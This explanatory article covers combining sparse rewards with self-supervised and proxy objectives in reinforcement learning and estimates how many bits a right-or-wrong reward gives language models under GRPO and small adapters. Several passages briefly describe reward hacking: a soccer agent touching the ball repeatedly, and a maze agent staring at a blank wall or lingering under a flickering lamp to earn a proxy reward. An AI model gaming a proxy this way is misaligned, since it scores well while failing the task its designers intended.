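# Combining Sparse Rewards with Self-Supervised Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

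## What are sparse rewards, self-supervised objectives and proxies?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a number called the reward scores the result, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, such as when a chess program wins or loses, or when a piece of code passes or fails its tests. Self-supervised learning hides part of the raw data, such as the next word of a sentence or the next frame of a video, and trains a network to predict it. Every word or frame supplies a target, so nobody has to score anything. Researchers combine the two because rewards measure success at the task but are rare, and prediction supplies many more targets, though these may have little to do with the task.

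An agent in a maze receives one image at every step, the view straight ahead, and can go forward, turn left or turn right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. The attempt ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 1,000 steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a maze to point out that an image does not determine the agent's location, because a view of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different move. The agent therefore needs an internal state, $s_t$, which it builds from the images and actions so far.

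### Policy, episode and return

The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. An episode (or rollout) is one complete attempt, from the first action to the exit or the time limit. The return from step $t$ onward adds up the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

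The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards further in the future. Murphy calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so shorter routes score slightly better. With $\gamma = 1$, that preference disappears. In Murphy's small grid-world example, every move from every cell then has the same best-case value, because the agent can always go back and reach the goal later.

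A reward is sparse when it is zero or absent at most steps, and typically it is a single success-or-failure score at the end of the episode. The maze reward fits exactly. There is nothing wrong with it as a statement of the task, since getting out is all that anyone wants from the agent. The trouble is in learning from it. (The test mazes of Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, are a little kinder: the goal pays 10, and apples along the way pay 1 each.)

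### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, $J(\theta)$. Two averages help in writing that direction down. The value $V(s)$ is the return that the current policy gets on average from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ there and then carries on as usual. Their difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage: how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The update is then

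$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The update multiplies this by the advantage, so an action becomes more likely if it turned out better than usual and less likely if it turned out worse. The size of the advantage scales the update. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over episodes that the agent produces with its current policy.

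The logarithm lets us estimate the gradient by running the policy, as OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, shows step by step. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of an average becomes another average, which we can estimate from repeated runs. The environment's probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$, so the method needs no map of the maze. Subtracting $V(s)$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

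Suppose the agent gets out in one episode out of ten, $\gamma = 1$, and we use the average return of 0.1 as a rough estimate of $V$. Every action in the successful episode then receives a weight of $+0.9$, and every action in the nine failures receives $-0.1$. If the agent spent 60 of the successful episode's 200 steps walking in a circle, those steps get the same $+0.9$ as the turn that led to the exit. The positive and negative weights on circling cancel out only over many episodes, because the agent also walks in circles in episodes that fail.

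The problem is worse for an untrained agent. If no episode reaches the exit, every return is 0, so the average and every weight are also 0. The update is then exactly zero, even though the agent has seen thousands of images.

### Self-supervised prediction

A network could still learn a good deal from those images, such as what a wall looks like up close, how the view shifts after a left turn, and that corridors continue around corners. *Loss is its own Reward* (Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2016) describes self-supervision as training on a substitute label that a program computes from the unlabelled input. In the maze, the input can be the images so far plus the agent's latest action, and the label can be the next image.

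The usual measure of success is the log loss. The network gives a probability $q$ to each possible next observation, and after the real one, $o_{t+1}$, has arrived the loss is

$$\ell_t = -\log_2 q(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, a_t).$$

If the network gave the real outcome a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss. The loss is 2 bits for a probability of one quarter, 10 bits for one in 1,024, and zero for a probability of one. Language models train on the same loss, but they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of the next image. Predicting every pixel is hard, so many methods use an easier task. In one, the network receives two successive images and predicts the action taken between them. With three possible actions, assigning each a probability of one third gives a loss of $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits, and the loss falls as the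 network learns how turning and walking change the view.

An episode of 1,000 steps thus yields about a thousand prediction targets and one reward. But what the network learns from those targets can be irrelevant to the task, such as the pattern of the wallpaper.

"Proxy objective" is the broader term for any training target, other than the task reward, that people use because they expect it to help with the task or stand in for the reward. Most proxies of interest here are self-supervised, but some are not, such as a hand-designed bonus of one point for each new room the agent enters. Predicting the upcoming reward from recent images is a borderline case. Shelhamer and colleagues classify it as self-supervised, but it is not self-supervised in the strict sense because it needs a reward to predict.

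### The combined objective

The simplest way to train on both signals is to add them:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{proxy}}(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer picks. The gradient of $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the negative of the policy gradient, because training minimises losses and maximises returns. With several proxies, each gets its own weight, as in the loss that Jaderberg and colleagues minimise. The gradients of the losses add up, so $\lambda \nabla L_{\text{proxy}}$ still moves the parameters before the agent has found the exit, when the policy gradient is zero. If $\lambda$ is too small, the proxy has no noticeable effect, and if it is too large, training mostly optimises the proxy.

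The prediction loss falls when predictions improve, at least on the images at hand, but a drop in $L_{\text{RL}}$ means very little, as OpenAI warns. $L_{\text{RL}}$ is computed on data from the current policy and does not measure how well that policy performs. Researchers have to look at the average return to tell whether the agent is improving.

### Three ways for a proxy to enter

Written as above, the proxy is an auxiliary loss. The network has a shared trunk that turns images into a representation, the internal features it uses to act and predict. Two separate output layers sit on top of the trunk, one for the policy and one for the prediction. The prediction loss trains its own output layer and the trunk, so it affects the agent's behaviour only through the features. Srinivas and Abbeel (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning for RL*, call this the simplest way to combine self-supervised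 and reinforcement learning.

A designer can also add the proxy to the reward, where it is called a proxy reward. The agent then receives $r_t + \beta\, r^{\text{proxy}}_t$ at each step, where $\beta$ is the proxy's weight. This makes the proxy part of the return, and therefore part of the advantage and the policy gradient. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, are proxy rewards.

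The proxy can also be trained first, so that the two losses are never summed. The network first trains on prediction alone, perhaps on images from an agent that moves at random. The designer then replaces the prediction layer with a policy layer on the same trunk and starts reinforcement learning. One weakness is that a competent agent sees parts of the maze that the randomly moving agent did not. Language models are also trained in this order, but a network that predicts the next token is already a policy whose actions are tokens, so the first stage provides behaviour as well as features.

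Of these, only the proxy reward gives the policy a reason to seek the proxy. The mathematics shows why. Let $\ell_\theta(\tau)$ be the prediction loss over an episode $\tau$, and let $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions in it. The parameters affect the average loss both by changing the predictions and by changing which episodes occur:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta(\tau)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(\tau)]}_{\text{predict better}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)]}_{\text{visit other places}}.$$

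An agent can lower its prediction loss by predicting better or by visiting other places. Training with an auxiliary loss does only the first, treating the images as given and improving the predictions on them. The part of the gradient it omits is a policy gradient with the loss in place of the advantage, and descending it would make hard-to-predict episodes rarer. Giving the agent $-\ell$ as a reward restores that part.

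If prediction is an auxiliary loss, the agent in the maze gains nothing from standing still. If the agent is instead rewarded for accurate predictions, standing in front of a blank wall becomes a good strategy, and the best one if the reward is large enough compared with the 1 at the exit. If it is rewarded for prediction *error*, it will head for corridors it hasn't seen yet, which may well lead it to the exit, but it will also linger anywhere that stays unpredictable, such as under a lamp that flickers at random. Shelhamer and colleagues anticipated a similar problem when they suggested turning their losses into rewards, and wrote that it may be crucial to reward progress in learning rather than the absolute loss.

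An auxiliary loss can still do harm. The trunk has limited capacity, so features for wallpaper may crowd out features for finding doors and make the agent act worse, even though no gradient trains it to seek out wallpaper.

Proxy rewards that people design by hand carry the same risk. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets a small reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game. A well-known safe form adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ scores how promising a state is. In the maze, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the exit. With $\gamma = 1$, a step closer then adds 1, a step back subtracts 1, and a walk around a loop adds 0 in total. The added rewards telescope, so the total differs from the original return only by a constant, and the best policy doesn't change. The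 guarantee holds for rewards of this form, and the maze version requires someone to already know the distance to the exit.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known argument for training on prediction compares learning to a cake. In *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in February 2016, Yann LeCun divided learning into three types by how much information the machine has to predict. Reinforcement learning is the cherry, with "a few bits for some samples". Supervised learning, which uses labels from people, is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Unsupervised learning, which includes self-supervised learning, is the cake itself, with millions of bits per sample. LeCun concluded that only unsupervised learning could supply enough information to train networks with billions of parameters, and that reinforcement learning "would take too many trials".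 Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the comparison to the NIPS conference of 2016, but it already appears in the slides of the February lecture.

The cake analogy draws on an older calculation by the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, which LeCun quotes in *A Path to AI* (2017), a set of slides that includes the same analogy. Hinton reasons that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain must set about $10^5$ synapses per second, and only the senses supply data that fast.

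LeCun's figure of millions of bits measures the raw size of the data. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, at 8 bits per colour channel, takes about 1.6 million bits to store, whereas picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10. Srinivas and Abbeel do this calculation for a large image collection, but caution that "Not all bits are equal" and that eight bits of colour convey much less than one bit of a label that a person chose. LeCun had conceded something similar by 2017, when he added "But these are unreliable bits!" to the unsupervised figure. In his 2016 lecture, he also admitted that nobody yet knew how to do unsupervised learning well, and that networks which predicted video produced a blurry average of the possible futures.

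Two papers made the case in deep reinforcement learning that year, one by Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind in November and one by Shelhamer and colleagues at Berkeley in December. Shelhamer and colleagues asked of reward, "Need the supervision be so narrow?" The two groups were among the first to argue for auxiliary losses in agents that learn from images. Shelhamer and colleagues list several other groups working on auxiliary losses at the same time. Jaderberg and colleagues trace the use of environment models as auxiliary tasks to a 1992 paper, but add that nobody had yet shown this approach to work in rich visual environments.

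## How many bits does a reward carry?

LeCun credited reinforcement learning with only a few bits. How few depends mainly on how often the learner already succeeds.

Suppose a language model has to complete a sentence with a single token, only one token is right, and the model gives that token probability $p$. If the model answers by sampling, $p$ is also its pass rate, the probability that the current policy succeeds at the task. A trainer can either reveal the right token, as in ordinary next-token training, or let the model guess and reveal only whether the guess was right.

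Revealing the token gives the model $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the log loss again. The verdict on a guess has two possible outcomes. "Right" has probability $p$ and carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, as much as revealing the token, because a model whose guess was right now knows the token. "Wrong" has probability $1-p$ and carries $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. On average, the verdict carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

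This is the binary entropy. It peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, where the outcome is certain.

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens guesses the correct token about once in 100,000 tries. Showing it the correct token provides 16.6 bits. A reward for a correct guess also provides 16.6 bits, but correct guesses are so rare that they add only 0.00017 bits to the average. A wrong guess provides about 0.00001 bits, because failure was almost certain. The reward therefore provides about 0.00018 bits per guess on average.

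| Pass rate | Bits if the trainer reveals the answer | Average bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At the lowest pass rate, the model needs about 92,000 verdicts to receive as many bits as one revealed token contains. That is close to the 100,000 guesses it would need on average to find the token by chance.

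Even at pass rates above one half, a verdict can't carry more information on average than the right answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess was right. The last row of the table seems to favour the verdict because it compares an average with a single case. The verdict's 0.47 bits is an average, while 0.15 bits is what the answer gives when it is the one the model expected. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, the answer is something else one time in ten, and it then gives much more information. Averaged over both cases, the revealed answer also gives 0.47 bits when there are two possible answers, and more when there are more than two.

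### The climb from a low pass rate

A pass/fail verdict carries almost no information until the model's pass rate reaches a few per cent, whereas a revealed answer is most informative when the pass rate is lowest. Reward is competitive only near the end of training, when the model is already fairly good. This is easy to miss on a linear axis from 0 to 1, where verdicts look reasonably informative over most of the range. A model that starts at a pass rate of 1/100,000 has to improve tenfold five times to get near 1, and on a logarithmic scale the stretch from 0.5 to 1 is only the last 6% of that improvement.

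The argument for the logarithmic scale assumes that every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Scaling laws, the power laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute, don't support this assumption, though people sometimes derive it from them. If the pass rate grew as a power of compute, each tenfold improvement would require multiplying the compute used so far by a fixed factor, so the last one would take the most. The 6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of training compute for which reward is useful.

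For a learner that has only the reward, however, the problem is worse than the logarithmic scale suggests. It needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get its first success, which is 100,000 attempts when $p = 1/100{,}000$ and 10,000 after a tenfold improvement. It would therefore spend most of its time on the earliest improvements. This is a good reason to train on prediction first and switch to reward once the model sometimes succeeds. Self-play in games also avoids the problem, because a program that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, so each result carries close to the maximum of 1 bit however good the program gets.

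### Bits per token

A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it receives a reward. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) examines how this affects the comparison between learning from rewards and learning from text. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of text, because that is how many it takes to identify a token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can use the preceding text to predict the next token, about 3 bits remain.

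As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity, roughly $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, by its roughly $10^{13}$ training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token. He is surprised that the numbers agree so well, and guesses that the model wastes some of the training signal and a similar share of its storage. The check supports little more than the order of magnitude.

For reinforcement learning, he uses the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, which is about 12,000 tokens for the first version and 23,000 for a later one. A single right-or-wrong reward at the end therefore provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an episode takes about a million output tokens, so the reward provides less than 1 bit per million tokens. These upper limits are about 30,000 and 3 million times lower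 than 3 bits per token.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts these figures but adds that a model generates text much less efficiently than it reads it, because memory speed limits generation. A token of reinforcement learning therefore provides less information and takes more hardware time.

The totals for whole training runs are small too. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which makes at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training episodes provide 5.3 million bits. Both totals are upper limits, because an episode yields a full bit only when the pass rate is one half. Thinking Machines used these totals to explain why reinforcement learning works even when it trains only a small set of added weights.

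Ord warns against reading too much into such ratios. He points out that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, has little value. He still thinks a factor of a million probably matters in practice. That seems right, but the ratio compares information about two different things, and we can't learn from it how many of the 3 bits per token concern the task.

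### When a whole group fails

Trainers of language models usually have the model attempt each problem several times and compare the attempts with one another. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the best-known method of this kind, attempt $i$ in a group of $K$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)},$$

and every token in the attempt gets that same advantage. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about $+3.9$ and each failure gets about $-0.26$. If eight succeed, the values are $+1$ and $-1$. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, as it was for the maze agent that never got out, and the group contributes nothing to the update.

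With independent attempts at the same pass rate, this happens with probability

$$p^K + (1-p)^K.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 16$, 85% of groups contain no success. At a pass rate of 1/100,000, only about one group in 6,000 contains a success. High pass rates also produce unanimous groups, but much less often at 0.9, where about 19% of groups succeed on every attempt. At 0.5, almost no group is unanimous.

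Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so the share of wasted groups has to be measured. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 attempts per problem, nearly 45% of groups failed completely early in training, and about 35% still did at the end. One would expect a small drop like this if many of the problems had pass rates close to zero, because the model can improve on a problem it never solves only through what it learns from other problems.

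*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of $-0.86$ across checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct attempt and relative test performance. This is weaker evidence of harm than the size of the correlation suggests, because a model that fails completely on more training problems is likely to be worse anyway, and would score lower on the test even if wasted groups did no damage.

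In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the reward, the size of the gradient is proportional to that standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.1 at a pass rate of 0.01. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this result and describes it as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That description is generous, since training still uses compute on every attempt at the other problems.

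A trainer can instead try to pick problems whose groups will contain both successes and failures. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, first train on a small subset of the problems and measure the pass rate of every problem before and after. Two problems may start with the same pass rate, but one may reach the range where groups are mixed while the model soon solves the other every time. Ellison and colleagues use both measurements to weight the problems for the main run. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters became more accurate at mathematical and logical reasoning with this weighting than with uniform sampling.

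### How many succeeded, and which ones

A list of $K$ independent verdicts has an entropy of $K \cdot H(p)$ bits. We can split this into the information in the number of successes, $M$, and the information in which attempts they were:

$$K \cdot H(p) = H(M) + H(\text{which attempts} \mid M).$$

At a pass rate of 0.01, the rewards from 16 attempts carry about 1.3 bits in total, with 0.67 bits for how many attempts succeeded and 0.63 for which ones. At a pass rate of one half, they carry 16 bits, with 3 for how many succeeded and 13 for which ones.

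The number of successes measures how hard the problem is for the current model. In GRPO, this number changes only how heavily each attempt is weighted. The direction of the update comes from which attempts succeeded, since only that information shows what the model should do more often.

At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 16 failures therefore still carries 0.23 bits of information, which a trainer can use to choose better problems. A policy gradient with a fixed baseline of 0.1 would also use the group to make all 16 failed attempts slightly less likely. GRPO gets no signal from the group because it subtracts the group's own average reward, which leaves every attempt with an advantage of exactly zero.

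However, 16 verdicts can carry much less than 16 bits about the problem. If eight attempts at a mathematics problem end in the same number, one verdict determines the other seven. Verdicts on attempts with $m$ different final answers can only show which of the $m$ is right, or that none is, so they carry at most $\log_2(m+1)$ bits about the answer. Even if all 16 attempts give different answers, that is at most 4.1 bits.

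### Objections to the count

A policy gradient has one component for every parameter in the network, often billions of them, but a pass/fail verdict contributes only one bit to it. The learner can compute $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$, the direction that makes the attempt $\tau$ more likely, as soon as it finishes writing, before anyone checks the answer. The verdict just supplies the number that multiplies this vector.

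To put this formally, let $S$ be the unknown right answer, $r$ the verdict and $g$ the resulting update. The mutual information $I(g; S)$ is the number of bits that the update contains about the answer, given what the model already knew. Then

$$I(g; S) \le I(\tau, r; S) = I(r; S \mid \tau) \le H(r \mid \tau) \le 1.$$

The first inequality holds because the learner computes $g$ from $\tau$ and $r$ alone. The equality holds because the model wrote $\tau$ without seeing $S$. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that sampled solutions without rewards contain no useful signal about the task. The argument works for a model that solves a mathematics problem without using outside tools, but it fails for an agent in a maze, because the images in the agent's episode depend on the maze.

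The one-bit limit applies only to a single pass-or-fail reward, and rewards don't have to be binary or come only at the end. A binary score at each of $T$ steps could carry up to $T$ bits. This is part of the appeal of process rewards, which score the steps of a solution. A 32-bit final score could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

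*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a graded reward with a binary one. Its models write programs together with the annotations a verifier needs to prove them correct. The verifier breaks each proof into separate obligations, and the graded reward depends on how many of them a program meets. A control run used the same environment, settings and number of episodes, but a program scored 1 if it verified and 0 otherwise. On code generation, the graded reward led to a success rate of 93.5%, against 71.0% for the binary one. On repairing annotations, the gap was much smaller, at 76.7% against 75.2%.

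The proposed explanation for the large gap is that the graded reward still ranks the attempts when every program in a group fails. This fits the zero-gradient calculation, and it would also explain the small gap if few groups on the repair task failed completely.

A more detailed reward does not guarantee more learning, though. In the blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small network had to memorise one number between 1 and $N$. When shown the answer, it needed 2 episodes for any $N$. With a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 129 episodes for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$, about as many as blind guessing would take. A reward for getting closer, which should have helped, made learning slower. The network took 7,004 episodes at $N = 10$, compared with 19 for the right-or-wrong reward, and at $N = 100$ it hadn't succeeded after 10,000. The post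 attributes this to reward hacking but doesn't rule out a badly tuned learner, so I would not put much weight on the result.

The strongest objection is that $H(p)$ is only an upper limit on what a learner could extract from a verdict, and a given algorithm may extract less. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) analyses a problem with many possible actions, one of them correct. With a fixed baseline above zero, each wrong guess makes the learner lower the probability of one particular wrong action, which has little to do with finding the right one. The noise from these updates outweighs the useful signal unless the batch is much larger than $1/p^2$. At a pass rate of 0.01, that means far more than 10,000 guesses, although one success takes only about 100 on average.

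In this simple setting, Osband's remedy is to skip the updates from failures. Every remaining update then points in the right direction, and the number of guesses required grows like $1/p$ instead of $1/p^2$. Each guess gets the same success-or-failure feedback either way, so the saving comes entirely from using that feedback better.

Counting bits can also make a problem look easier than it is. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) constructed environments where an agent needs only a moderate number of episodes in principle, but exploring takes provably more computation than the corresponding prediction problem. The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption, and the environments are artificial, but the result rules out any general rule for calculating the computation an agent needs from the number of bits it receives.

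### Learning digits from right and wrong

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) compared learning from verdicts with learning from labels on a very simple task, classifying the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST image collection. One network sampled one of the ten digits for each image and received only a verdict on whether the digit was right. Another network of the same design trained on the labels. Both trained on batches of 100 images for 10,000 steps, so the first received a million verdicts.

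This is a mild test of the theory. An untrained network is right one time in ten, so a label carries 3.3 bits and a right-or-wrong verdict carries 0.47 bits. A label therefore carries about 7 times as much information as a verdict, compared with 92,000 times as much for an untrained language model.

The network trained on labels learned faster, but only partly because labels carry more bits than rewards. A policy gradient maximises the expected number of correct guesses, which is the sum of the success probabilities $p(x)$ over the images $x$, whereas training on labels with the log loss maximises the sum of $\log p(x)$. Because $\nabla_\theta\, p(x) = p(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(x)$, the expected policy gradient is the label gradient with each image weighted by its current success probability. An image that the network gets right 99% of the time has 99 times the weight of one that it gets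 right 1% of the time, though the network has more to learn from the second.

Osband checked this by letting the network guess many times per image. With enough guesses, the verdicts effectively reveal the label, so the shortage of bits disappears. The error of the ordinary policy gradient fell, but only to the level of the exact policy gradient, which has no sampling noise.

Osband's method got below that floor with the same kind of feedback. It weights each update by a function of the advantage times the surprise of the action, so that unlikely successes count for more and unlikely failures for less. With one guess per image, this closed about half the gap to training on labels. A large part of the gap therefore came from how the policy gradient used the feedback, which calculating entropy would not reveal.

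*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) repeated the experiment. After 10,000 steps, the error was 5.3% for the ordinary policy gradient, 5.9% for GRPO with one guess per image, and 2.9% for Kaddour's method, which also uses a wrong guess as evidence against that digit. In Osband's later experiments, with the learning rate tuned for each variant, even the ordinary policy gradient eventually reached about 0.5% error when told only whether each guess was right.

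Kaddour also trained a small transformer to reverse a string of ten binary tokens, rewarding it only if the whole string was right. Random guessing succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. After the same number of attempts, Kaddour's method got 19% of strings wrong, GRPO got 49% wrong, and Osband's method and PPO, another widely used policy-gradient method, each got more than 95% wrong. Kaddour invented the winning method and ran the comparison, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. But the differences are large, even though every method received the same kind of pass-or-fail reward.

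### The rest of the episode

The reward is only a small part of the information that a language-model agent receives during an episode, as it is for the agent in the maze. A coding agent also reads files and error messages. At 3 bits per token, a 300-token error message contains about 900 bits. Unlike the reasoning that a model samples from its own probabilities, these bits come from the environment, and some of them indicate why an attempt failed.

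Attempts in a group can differ a lot even when they all fail. One coding agent may have found the faulty function and broken it further, while another never opened the right file. Final outcomes can't be used to rank such attempts, so *TRCA* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on long tasks, sets their group-relative advantage to zero and uses scores for individual steps to distinguish them.

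A plain policy gradient uses observations only as inputs to the policy and does not train the network to predict the next image or error message. Observations carry many more bits than the reward, but learning to predict them requires a second loss.

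## Why does reinforcement learning on language models work with so few bits?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often gives a reasoning model only right-or-wrong verdicts on its answers, yet the model still improves quickly. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 competition mathematics problems. After 140 updates with GRPO, the model solved 77.5% of held-out problems on its first attempt, up from 64.5%. The updates used about 1.15 million verdicts. Each carries at most one bit, so the rewards carried at most about 1.15 million bits, or 140 kilobytes.

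Large gains can come even sooner, within a few dozen updates and sometimes within ten. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's trainers used 512 attempts per update, so ten updates carried at most 5,120 bits. At 3 bits per token, next-token training gets that much from 1,700 tokens, or about three pages of text. Training on so little text would be unlikely to make a model noticeably better at mathematics.

### Bits about the goal

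Reinforcement learning may work with so few bits because nearly all the information in a reward concerns the goal. Next-token training supplies far more bits, but they are spread over everything people write about, so most of them may have nothing to do with the goal. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how many of those bits are relevant to any given task.

Morris and colleagues propose a version of this explanation for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions token by token. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it correct, so the model has to learn all of them. With rewards, the features that matter correlate with success and the others don't, so over many attempts the useful part of the signal adds up and the rest cancels out.

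The cancelling follows from a standard identity. If the model $\pi_\theta$ writes the attempts $y$ itself, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0.$$

Making every attempt at problem $x$ more likely changes nothing on average. Once the trainer multiplies each attempt's gradient by its advantage, what remains is the part that correlates with success. If the solutions come from another writer, whose habits we can describe by a distribution $q$, the average is instead

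$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\nabla_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the writer's. This gradient pulls the model towards the writer's habits in every respect, including notation and sentence length.

The hypothesis also gets weaker support from comparisons with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. This fine-tuning supplies a target for every token, and by some accounts it works less well than reinforcement learning, which seems to suggest that the extra targets drown the signal. However, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, the policy gradient gives the same update as this fine-tuning, making successful attempts more likely and ignoring failures. Any gap between the two methods must therefore come from something else, such as the use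 of failures or how often the trainer draws fresh attempts. The gap may also be small, since *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on successful attempts is often a strong method to compare against.

### How small a change is enough?

If reinforcement learning adds little information, a small change to the network should be able to hold it. One way to restrict the change is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

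$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank $r$, $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\gamma$ is a constant. With a rank of 1, the trainer adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

Thinking Machines compared adapters of many sizes with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters learned as fast as large ones at first but then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

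The company had expected this from counting bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, the model in its main experiment, has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly twenty times the 320,000 that the rewards could carry. Worked solutions could fill the same adapter, since 10,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each contain up to 10 million bits at about 1 bit per token, a typical loss on such data.

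Morris and colleagues then made the adapter far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, first factorises each weight matrix and keeps the two directions along which it acts most strongly. A 2-by-2 matrix $M$ recombines these directions, and the method builds $M$ as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$:

$$M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u, \qquad W' = W + U\Sigma M V^\top.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the factorisation and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the weights $v_i$. If every matrix in the network shares the same $v_i$, the whole model has $u$ trainable numbers.

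With 13 trained parameters ($u = 13$), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, under reinforcement learning that rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, and 83% under supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the accuracies were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits. The training run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which gave 90,000 verdicts. The improvement therefore takes far less information than the rewards could carry, even though that total is also small.

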